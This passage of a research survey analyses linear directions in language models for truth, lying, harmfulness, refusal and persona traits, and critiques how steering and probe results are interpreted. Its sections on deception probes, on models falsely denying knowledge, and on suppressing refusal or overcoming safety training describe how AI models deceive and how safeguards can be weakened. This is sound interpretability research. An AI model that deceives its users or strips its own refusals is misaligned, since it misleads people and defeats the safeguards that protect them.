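When a model has no information about whether a statement is true, the statement's position on the truth axis depends on why models represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. After processing a false claim, a model can then predict the next words better if it assigns higher probability to further false claims. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial data with this pattern first memorized individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

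This is a version of the signed-quantity explanation in which the quantity is the reliability of the text. As with film reviews, a statement that gives no evidence about reliability should leave the total unchanged. A claim the model cannot judge should therefore lie between true and false claims, apart from the effects of any other differences between them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) reached a different conclusion in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They studied 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each dataset contained true statements, false statements and statements they called "neither". The "neither" statements used invented names that the models could not have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

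The researchers trained an "is-true" probe to separate true statements from everything else, and an "is-false" probe to do the same for false statements. They argue that the two probes' directions should be opposite if truth is a single signed axis, but they found that the directions were not opposite. They measured this with the *effective rank* of the pair, which is 1 for two directions on the same line and 2 for perpendicular directions of equal length. It was 1.73 for an ordinary multiclass probe that used the last token and 1.93 for their own method, sAwMIL, which uses every token in the sentence.

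These numbers overstate how close the directions are to perpendicular. With the usual definition of effective rank (the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values), two unit vectors have an effective rank of 1.73 when their cosine is −0.82 and 1.93 when it is −0.50. The ordinary probe's directions could therefore be strongly opposed.

The larger problem is that the third class can itself keep the is-true and is-false directions from lying on one line. Suppose truth is a perfect signed axis, with true statements at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The "neither" statements are at (0, h) because their invented names add a feature unrelated to truth, such as unfamiliarity. The is-true direction must then point away from both false and unfamiliar statements, and the is-false direction away from both true and unfamiliar ones. Both directions therefore have a component pointing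 away from unfamiliarity.

Let the classes be equally large. The is-true direction from a difference of means is (1, 0) minus the average of the other two classes, or (1.5, −h/2). The is-false direction is (−1.5, −h/2). A support vector machine, the kind of classifier that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used, instead looks for the widest gap between a class and the rest. When h is at most 1, this gives (1, −h) and (−1, −h). The cosines are:

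| h | Difference of means | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.33 | −0.98 | −0.80 |
| 0.58 | −0.93 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0 |

These figures are only illustrations, because real classes are clouds of points rather than single points. They show that shifting the third class modestly sideways is enough to produce effective ranks like those in the study, even when truth has only one dimension.

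The sAwMIL method trains both probes to reject the tokens before the answer, such as "The city of", because the sentence has no truth value at that point. Both directions can therefore include another shared component, one that marks the end of a claim. This may be why the sAwMIL directions were less opposed than those of the ordinary probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take the weaker opposition as evidence that models represent true and false as related concepts rather than as poles.

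The study shows that a single true–false axis handles statements about invented names badly. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these "neither" statements as true or false. Probes with a third class did much better. But this could be because models represent unfamiliarity separately from truth, which is compatible with a signed truth axis.

Invented names are also a questionable neutral baseline. Many people would call the sentence about Staakess false, since there is no such city. Better-matched baselines would be questions such as "Is the city of Paris in France?", which use real names and assert nothing, or real facts too obscure for the model to know. If the directions from these baselines to true and false statements were also far from opposite, the case against a bipolar truth axis would be much stronger.

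The steering experiment doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers shifted the activation just before the answer forwards or backwards along the is-true direction, and compared the change in the probability of the correct answer with the change for a random one. The difference between forwards and backwards was 0.44 standard deviations for sAwMIL and 0.16 for a difference of means. So the sign of the intervention matters, but lowering the probability of "France" after "Paris is in" is not the same as making the model confident in a false answer.

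### Lying is not the same as being wrong

A truth direction concerns whether statements are true, but lying also depends on what the speaker believes. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that a model asserts but believes to be false. They take a model's beliefs to be what it consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie. A model that is sincerely wrong about the capital of Australia says something false without lying.

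Truth directions can still detect some lies. Bürger and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, with or without an incentive to lie. A classifier based on t_G and a separate direction for grammatical polarity distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. In such scenarios, the lie contradicts facts stated in the prompt, so the model has the information to recognize it as false.

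Researchers can also compare honest and deceptive behaviour directly. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt a published direction of this kind for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They had the model answer questions while playing eight deceptive and seven honest characters, then subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one. A lie should have a higher projection on this direction than an honest answer.

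In one test, the lies were false claims of ignorance about hazardous questions that the model could demonstrably answer. The order was reversed at layer 20, where the direction had an AUC of 0.148, so it ranked a random honest answer above a random lie about 85% of the time. At layer 40, the AUC was 0.593.

In this test, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916. Any direction that responds to the words "I do not know" will therefore have an AUC far from 0.5, either above or below it. At layer 40, the top 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.926. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so about 2.5% should also score below 0.074. The score of 0.148 at layer 20 therefore does not show that honesty and deception had swapped ends, and it is not unusual if the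 spread at that layer is similar.

The researchers then added ten characters, including some who know an answer but claim not to. A direction built from these characters alone flagged 88% of the lies in the test, but also 95% of the honest denials. It flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was evidently detecting the wording.

To control for this, they compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The three main honest-versus-deceptive directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733.

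A direction for *knowledge* did somewhat better. The researchers wrote the same denials into the model's replies to 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could. Subtracting the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones gave a direction that scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat the random range in Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and barely beat it in Qwen, but did not in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials were still replies to different questions, so some of the effect could come from the topics.

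These lies have the same structure as negated sentences. "I don't know" is false if the model knows the answer and true if it doesn't, while "I know" is the reverse. Whether the reply is a lie depends on both its wording and the model's knowledge. A direction that detects lies among denials by tracking only knowledge will get the labels backwards on claims of knowledge, just as t_A does on negated sentences.

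Honest-versus-deceptive directions can be useful for detecting other kinds of lies. With the new characters included, the direction had an average AUC of 0.899 over five datasets of Llama's lies, including the one about hazardous questions. The same method gave only 0.441 in Qwen. But the direction may not be specific to deception. When the researchers left out the hazardous questions, a direction from sycophantic and anti-sycophantic characters, with no deceptive ones, transferred between datasets slightly better than the honest-versus-deceptive direction (0.936 against 0.917).

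The direction also affects what the model says. In 27 role-play scenarios where Llama had a reason to hide a fact, adding the deceptive-minus-honest vector reduced its average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. Two random directions had no such effect. The steered replies took on the deceptive characters' style of speaking, which may account for the drop. The result does not show that subtracting the vector would make the model more honest than usual.

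Both versions of the direction are differences between two groups, so they put honesty and deception at opposite ends by construction. The model's ordinary assistant character could serve as a neutral baseline. If it is about as honest as the honest characters, the average for those characters will lie close to the baseline, and deception will look like a unipolar concept whose absence is honesty.

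## Harmfulness and refusal

"Harmful" has at least two opposites, "harmless" and "beneficial". Asking for a cake recipe is harmless, while asking how to organise meals for a sick neighbour is also beneficial. A direction that separates harmful requests from other requests could have either harmless or beneficial requests at its opposite end. Most studies compare harmful requests only with ordinary ones, so their results don't show which.

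### What counts as harmless

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed a typical harm direction in 12 small models. The direction was the difference between the average activations for 100 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 100 from Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions. It separated new harmful prompts from new benign ones with an average AUC of 0.975, even though the test included prompts from three collections not used to compute it.

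This supports the readout claim, but the comparison is unipolar, because general-purpose instructions are much closer to a neutral baseline than to requests that benefit other people. If harm is simply present or absent, the end of this direction opposite harm is ordinary text.

Other studies define the harmless class differently, but none of their definitions isolates benefit:

- *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, such as embezzling an employer's funds and handling them honestly. It also grades requests by severity, and the mildest level is help with a monthly budget.
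- *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) counts a response as harmless if a judge gives it a harm score below 3.
- *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) puts decisions that protect people, ordinary help and refusals into the same "not harmful" class.

This vagueness goes back at least to the Helpful and Harmless dataset. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of that dataset, found that the dataset's creators had collected the "harmless" part without clear guidelines on what counts as harmless.

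Harmful and ordinary requests also differ in ways unrelated to harm. AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so punctuation alone nearly separates the two collections. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the final punctuation, but differences in vocabulary are harder to remove. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, computed directions for seven types of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B, also with Alpaca as the harmless class. The AUC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. When they reworded the test prompts, it fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8, and rose again later in training. A high AUC on the original prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm.

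The seven directions never merged into one. The directions for violence and financial crime stayed fairly close together, while the one for privacy violations remained apart, so reversing "harm" could mean different things for different kinds of harm.

One result does look like a contrast between the presence and absence of harm. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured the cosine between each prompt's activation and the layer's harm direction across the layers of four models. The cosine rose from near zero in early layers to about 0.4 or more in late ones for harmful prompts, but stayed near zero on average for benign prompts. However, the study used raw activations without subtracting a neutral average, so zero has no special meaning on this scale. It also had no class of beneficial prompts, which might have had negative cosines.

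The "harmless" direction does not seem to be a general direction for "good" either. In the two Qwen models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied, the harmlessness vector had average cosines of −0.12 to −0.17 with the vector for logical validity. If the two vectors shared a component for approval, these cosines would have been positive.

### Judging harm and declining to answer

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, so the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests may reflect refusal as much as harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to tell the two apart by studying cases where models refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. Together with the models' correct responses, these cases give all four combinations of harm and refusal.

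Zhao and colleagues compared activations in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. *HARC* (2026) later reported a similar separation of harmfulness and refusal in five model families.

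The harmfulness direction came from the first position and the refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Llorente-Saguer made a similar comparison in four other models and found an average angle of about 73°, a cosine of 0.29. Both of these directions came from the same two kinds of prompt, so the same subtraction can give a harm direction or a refusal direction depending on where the researcher reads the activations.

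Despite their low cosine, each of Llorente-Saguer's two directions separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other's activations, so they are not independent as detectors. This is unsurprising, since the harmful requests in these datasets are mostly the ones that models refuse.

Steering separates them better. Adding either vector can make a model refuse a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. To find out whether the model had also changed its judgement, Zhao and colleagues asked it whether the request could cause harm. It had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The authors' slides give these examples:

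| Request | Answer without steering | Harmfulness vector | Refusal vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (vector added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (vector subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness vector changes the judgement in both directions. The refusal vector evidently doesn't make the model consider the cake dangerous, because the answer stays "No". It even produces "No" for the bomb, which, taken literally, means the request is harmless. This is probably because refusals often begin with "No" and the vector promotes such words.

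This explanation relies on a forced choice between two words. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the authors say that without the forced choice, a model steered towards refusal sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

The opposite of "refuse" is therefore "answer", and the opposite of "harmful" in this test is "not harmful". A model can be at both the answering end of the first axis and the harmful end of the second. Zhao and colleagues found that further training that made models accept harmful requests hardly changed their representation of harm. Llorente-Saguer likewise found that harm was as easy to detect in modified models without the usual refusal mechanism as in the originals, with AUCs differing by at most 0.003.

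Subtracting the harmfulness vector reverses the model's judgement, but the question did not include an answer such as "this would help people". The result is therefore equally compatible with a signed axis from harm to benefit and an axis from harm to its absence.

### Several directions for refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons, including that a request is dangerous, leaves out essential information or asks for something the model cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of such requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Most of the directions were computed with the same benign prompts as a baseline, which probably makes them look somewhat more alike than they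 are.

They then added each direction at a range of strengths. The directions had similar dose-response curves. As the strength increased, the model refused more of both the harmful and the benign prompts, until it refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy, asking for missing details or politely deflecting.

Some simple geometry can explain how different directions have the same effect. Suppose each refusal direction is proportional to c + aᵢ, where c is a shared component that triggers refusal and aᵢ determines its style. If these components are all perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between two refusal directions is

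(c + a₁) · (c + a₂) / (|c + a₁| |c + a₂|) = |c|² / (2|c|²) = 0.5.

Adding the same amount of either direction moves the activation equally far along c, so the refusal rates rise together. This agrees with Joad and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders and found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, along with others specific to one kind.

These directions have many kinds of refusal at one end and ordinary compliance at the other. This makes refusal look like a unipolar concept, but that is partly a result of using ordinary compliance as the baseline. Eager or overly obliging replies might lie beyond ordinary compliance, but comparing refusals only with normal answers can't show this.

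Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, provide some evidence that compliance and refusal are not exact opposites. They instructed a model to be compliant, then to be the reverse, and used the difference in average activations as the direction for a compliant persona. The cosine between this direction and the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

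Refusal nevertheless depended on the persona. With the compliant persona, Llama refused 1.6% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 97.4% normally. Removing the persona component brought the rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. A model can therefore stop refusing without its activations moving far backwards along the refusal direction.

Llama refused less often under the compliant persona, but it didn't always comply. Zhong and Li classified 42% of its replies as real answers and 56% as degenerate, meaning incoherent or partial. A test that recorded only refusals would have counted both groups as the opposite of refusal.

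### A test with three classes

To find out what lies opposite harm, a researcher needs harmful, neutral and actively beneficial examples that match in topic and wording. One set of acts might be:

- harmful: "She emptied her father's savings account"
- neutral: "She checked her father's savings account"
- beneficial: "She topped up her father's savings account"

Let h be the harmful average minus the neutral average, and b the beneficial average minus the neutral one. The main possibilities then predict different results:

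| What the model represents | Beneficial acts on the harm axis | Cosine of h and b | Neutral text after subtracting h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed axis from harm to benefit | On the far side of neutral | Near −1 | Becomes beneficial |
| Harm as present or absent | Level with neutral | Near 0 | Stays neutral or becomes garbled |
| Mainly how strongly an act affects someone | On the same side as harm | Above 0 | Describes less important events |

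Each vector in such a test needs its own neutral examples. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), directions for six non-moral concepts that all used the same 40 neutral statements had an average cosine of 0.53, while directions for six moral concepts with their own matched comparisons averaged 0.26.

Models normally refuse harmful requests and answer both neutral and beneficial ones, so refusal separates harmful requests from the rest but does not distinguish neutral from beneficial. If a measured harm direction contained a large refusal component, harm could look unipolar even in a model with a signed axis from harm to benefit. Descriptions of acts avoid much of this problem because they do not ask the model to do anything. Researchers who use requests could read the activations at the end of the instruction and include cases where the model refuses a harmless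 request or answers a harmful one.

No published study appears to have run the full test on either requests or acts, but several have run parts of it.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) derived an axis by subtracting the average activation for 48 harmful acts from the average for 48 virtuous ones. The positions of 464 other scenarios on this axis correlated with human moral ratings of those scenarios. The axis measures moral value better than one derived by comparing harmful acts with ordinary requests would, but it doesn't show where neutral acts lie.

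The good end of a moral axis may also represent other kinds of good, such as correct grammar. Cho and colleagues asked models and people to rate the grammar of sentences about moral and immoral acts. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. The model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Subtracting a moral vector could therefore also change a model's judgments about things other than morality.

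*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) nearly has the right three classes. It compares generous and selfish personas in a task where the model divides money with another player. It also includes a neutral prompt, with which the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, but uses it only as a benchmark for behaviour. Recording activations on the neutral prompt too would let researchers measure both personas from a common baseline.

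*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) hints that kindness isn't the opposite of harm. Tagliabue and colleagues computed a pain direction in 25 models and applied it to text about how someone treats the model. Harmful treatment scored +0.43, kind treatment −0.03 and neutral treatment −0.35, the order given in the last row of the table of predictions. Kind and harmful acts may share a component for having an effect on the model. But the direction is for pain, which Tagliabue and colleagues say has no clean opposite, so the result may not apply to harm in general.

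The steering evidence is harder to interpret. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had Gemma 4 12B rate the motives of a doctor who learns of a colleague's fraud. They built vectors from stories in which people act out of duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm. Adding a vector for intent to harm minus duty raised the rating for intent to harm, as expected, but also raised the rating for concern for others. Even adding a vector for self-interest minus concern for others raised the rating for concern for others. In another experiment, they subtracted twice the vector for intent to harm minus concern for others. This should have raised the rating for concern for others, but the rating fell to 1.26 on a scale from 1 to 6.

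A simpler explanation for this apparent conflict with a signed axis is that the vectors probably contain a component for "give a high number", which would raise or lower several ratings at once. Wu and Shi computed the vectors at the token where the model gives its rating, which should be high for stories that state the motive and low for stories that state the opposite one. A test that has the model continue a neutral story, instead of rating one, would avoid this problem.

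## Character traits, and what subtracting a trait vector does

A character trait only shows across many replies. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, presents a method for turning a short description of almost any trait into a direction called a *persona vector*. Researchers can subtract this vector as easily as add it, but whether subtraction produces an opposite trait depends partly on what they compared to get the vector.

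### How to make a persona vector

The main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the habit of making up facts. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, both reuse the method. For evil, the steps are roughly these:

1. A capable language model writes five pairs of instructions, one of each pair to be evil and the other not to be. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide.
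2. The model under study answers 20 of the questions under each of the ten instructions, which gives 200 combinations. The other 20 questions are for testing.
3. A judge model scores the answers for evil from 0 to 100, and the researchers discard answers that did not follow their instruction.
4. They average the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two kinds of instruction.
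5. They subtract the "not evil" average from the "evil" one at each layer, and keep the layer where steering works best.

Anthropic describes the contrast as "evil vs. non-evil", and Izawa and colleagues call the second set of instructions "neutral". An assistant told not to be evil probably answers much as it usually does. If so, the vector points from ordinary answers to evil ones, and its negative points back toward ordinary ones.

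### What subtracting "evil" does

Anthropic's researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on data that made them more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Subtracting the matching vector while the trained models ran reversed the change, but it could also lower their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better. The models then did not have to develop the trait themselves to fit the data, and they lost little or no general ability.

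This is good evidence that the vectors affect the traits, but it only shows that subtraction can remove a trait. The judge's scale also doesn't measure the opposite of a trait, because an ordinary reply and a saintly one both score about 0 for evil.

A result in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) helps explain what subtraction can do. In a simplified model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each next token by exp(αM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here M is how much more likely the token is after the evil examples than after the others, on a log scale. Suppose the same holds for whole replies, with M = 3 for cruel replies and 0 for ordinary ones. The effect of subtraction then depends on the value of M for heroic replies (the figures are invented, with α = 1 or −1):

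| Reply | Unsteered | Added, heroic M = 0 | Subtracted, heroic M = 0 | Subtracted, heroic M = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | 2% | 29% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | 95% | 69% | 97% | 61% |
| Heroic | 3% | 2% | 3% | 39% |

If the evil examples make heroic and ordinary replies less likely to the same degree, subtracting the vector removes the remaining cruelty and changes almost nothing else. If they reduce the likelihood of heroic replies much more than that of ordinary ones, subtracting the vector produces heroism. A judge who scored only evil could not tell the last two columns apart.

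### Vectors for both ends of a trait

The *Big Five* model in psychology describes personality with five dimensions, each with two named ends. Feng and colleagues made a separate persona vector for each of the ten ends, using Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for opposite ends, such as outgoing and solitary, had strongly negative cosine similarities with each other. The researchers take this as confirmation that the traits are opposites.

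The method could produce such cosines by itself, though. A model told *not* to be outgoing may well act solitary, in which case the "outgoing" vector already contains a reversed "solitary" component. Suppose the model represents the two traits as perpendicular displacements from neutral, o and s, each of length 1. Suppose also that telling it to avoid one trait moves it a fraction f of the way to the other. The two persona vectors are then o − f s and s − f o, and their cosine is

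−2f / (1 + f²).

The cosine is 0 if avoiding a trait means being neutral, −0.8 if f is one half, and −1 if f is 1. Strongly negative cosines are therefore weak evidence for the geometric claim unless the researchers measure both ends from the same kind of neutral answer.

The steering results are more informative. Each row below shows how strongly the answers expressed a trait, from 0 to 100, when Feng and colleagues added different multiples of that trait's own vector:

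| Trait | −1 | Unsteered | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
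| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Subtracting a trait vector always reduced the trait, but the reduction often differed greatly in size from the increase caused by adding the vector. Adding the "careless" vector raised carelessness by 81 points, while subtracting it could lower carelessness by only 2.

These scores do not show whether a less outgoing model became solitary or just flat. Feng and colleagues also used scenarios based on a standard Big Five questionnaire, which scores each dimension on one scale from low to high. For nine of the ten vectors, the score changed almost linearly as the vector's multiple went from −1 to 2. The outgoing vector minus the solitary vector also raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector alone. This supports the causal claim, although a judge might also give a flat answer a low score for extraversion.

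*The Steerable Self* reports a similar two-way effect in small Llama models. Adding difference-of-means vectors shifted the models most consistently towards both the high and low ends of the Big Five traits, and raised average judge scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with a probe's direction or removing a direction did not reliably change behaviour, even though all three methods worked best at the same layers.

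### Ceilings

One cause of unequal effects is that a trait score cannot rise much if it is already near its maximum. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give an account of steering that predicts this. Suppose the log-odds that a model shows a trait depend on the dot product of its activation with a direction d. Adding m times d then raises the log-odds by m|d|², whatever the text. Examples of the trait in the prompt also raise them, with diminishing returns:

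log [P(trait) / P(not trait)] = b + a m + γ Nᵏ,

where b is the starting value, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and k are constants fitted to the model, with k below 1.

Equal shifts in log-odds can produce very unequal changes in probability. Log-odds of 3 correspond to a probability of 95%. A shift of +2 raises this to 99.3%, a gain of about 4 percentage points, while a shift of −2 lowers it to 73%, a loss of 22 points. From log-odds of −3, or 5%, the same two shifts give 27% and 0.7%. So for a trait that a model rarely shows, such as evil, adding the vector seems to have a large effect and subtracting it almost none, even if both change the log-odds equally.

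Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 example answers in character, then asked whether it would make various statements. The equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the average probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. Subtracting a persona's vector increased the number of examples needed to bring the persona out, but did not make it impossible. The other end of this scale is defined only as behaviour that does not match the persona, and the questions allowed only "yes" or "no". The account therefore explains lopsided effects without implying that psychopathy has an opposite.

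It explains some of the scores for Big Five traits better than others. As a rough check, one can treat each score as a probability (7.7 out of 100 as 7.7%) and convert it to log-odds. The log-odds for "self-interested" then change by about −0.5, +0.5 and +1.1 at strengths of −1, +1 and +2, almost exactly in proportion to the strength. For "calm", however, they change by −3.0 at −1 and only +0.1 at +1. An increase of 3.0 would have given a score of 99.8, but no score in the table is above 97.7. The judge may rarely give higher scores, which would create a ceiling below 100.

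The ceiling also affects behaviour that the vectors were not made to change. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of harmful prompts in AdvBench. Adding the "inventive" vector raised this rate to 29.8%, and adding its opposite, "consistent", lowered it to 20.5%. But the model was already calm and dependable, and adding either of those vectors changed the rate by less than half a percentage point. Adding "nervous", the opposite of "calm", lowered the rate by 4.2 points, so not every pair had opposite side effects.

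A study that only adds vectors can easily mistake a trait at its ceiling for one that steering cannot change. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in two open models, at strengths from 0 to 2.5. They called a trait "natural" if its score was at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10, "steerable" if it started lower and rose by at least 10, and "intractable" if it started low and stayed there. For the 19 general traits, which include sarcasm, optimism and the Big Five, the counts were:

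| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The usual method produced no vector for evil, the nineteenth trait in gpt-oss-20b. The largest gains across all 53 traits were mostly for exaggerated or undesirable styles, such as hyperbole.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults, not on the defaults. This is true of their experiment, but they might have found otherwise if they had subtracted trait vectors. "Calm" and "dependable" in Feng and colleagues' table meet the definition of natural traits, yet subtracting their vectors lowered the scores by 41 and 25 points. Zeng and colleagues also averaged the gains over several layers, which can hide a strong effect at one of them. When Feng and colleagues tested five layers, adding "careless" gave a score of 84 at the best layer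 but no more than 18 at the others.

### Resistance from post-training

The score for "self-interested" started at 7.7 and rose by only 5 points, while the score for "careless" started even lower and rose by 81. A ceiling cannot explain the small increase, because the score had plenty of room to rise. Feng and colleagues attribute it to safety training, which is part of *post-training*, the stage that turns a next-word predictor into a helpful assistant. Safety training discourages selfishness more directly than carelessness.

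The trait may not be the obstacle. In a separate test on LLaMA-3-8B, the same method scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism, which is at the same end of the agreeableness dimension. Feng and colleagues cite this as a success in overcoming safety training. The resistance depends on the model, the wording of the trait or the quality of the vector.

Post-training can also interfere with extracting a trait vector, before any steering takes place. Zeng and colleagues could not compute an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to play an evil character, leaving no examples to average. If a model complies only weakly, the resulting vector may be too short or point the wrong way. This problem mainly affects traits that training discourages.

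Context can also limit steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode Big Five vectors. Some settings, such as customer service, resisted both the vectors and the prompts.

A similar asymmetry exists for language, where no values are involved. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered seven models between pairs of languages. Steering towards English was more stable than steering away from it, but between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently more stable. Models often default to English, so one explanation is that it is easier to push a model towards its default than away from it. If so, subtracting "evil" from an assistant that has learned to be evil would be relatively easy, because it would push the model back towards its default.

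### Scattered examples

A persona vector is an average over many examples, which may point in different directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun subtracted the activation for the answer that didn't show the behaviour from the activation for the answer that did. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the average difference.

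As with sentiment, the average difference can be stable even when individual examples align with it only weakly. If the average cosine between pairs of differences is 0.04, for example, the steering vector has a cosine of only about 0.2 with a typical difference. The vector then moves a text mostly in directions unrelated to that text's own version of the trait, and for some texts it will push the wrong way.

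Scatter of this kind makes both adding and subtracting the vector unreliable. If the examples vary more at one end than at the other, steering towards the more varied end is less reliable. Sycophantic replies all flatter the user, but other replies might be blunt, neutral, curious or hostile, so adding a sycophancy vector has a fairly definite effect, while subtracting it moves the model towards an average of many styles. Broad identities probably have the same problem. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that specific style cues and simple traits such as power-seeking were highly steerable, and whole identities much less so.

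Even a well-aligned vector can have uneven effects. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the ideal direction for a given text runs from its current activation to that of a fluent text with the desired concept. A general steering vector also has a component perpendicular to this direction, which can favour either the desired concept or competing ones. Two vectors at the same angle to the ideal direction can therefore have different effects. Researchers can estimate the size of the perpendicular component but cannot predict whether it will help. Subtracting a vector has a different target text, and so a different ideal direction, which means that a vector that works when added may not work when subtracted.

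### Overshooting into incoherent text

A large enough push in any direction breaks the model. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates this damage from the intended effect by comparing two replies to the same prompt, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. The log-odds between the two replies measure the model's *preference*. Their total probability measures its *utility*, or ability to produce any sensible reply.

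In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the preference log-odds changed roughly linearly at small steering strengths and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the activations a model can handle lie close to a curved surface, and that steering in a straight line eventually moves them off it. Under their account, the safe distance can differ between the two directions, so a strength that is harmless in one could be destructive in the other.

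Izawa and colleagues found that, for six traits including evil, sycophancy and humour, text from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became incoherent at lower strengths, and more abruptly, when they added a trait vector than when they subtracted it. They explain that subtraction moves the model towards neutral text, which it produces all the time, while addition moves it towards extreme text that it rarely produces. Steering only three attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, did less damage for the same strength of trait.

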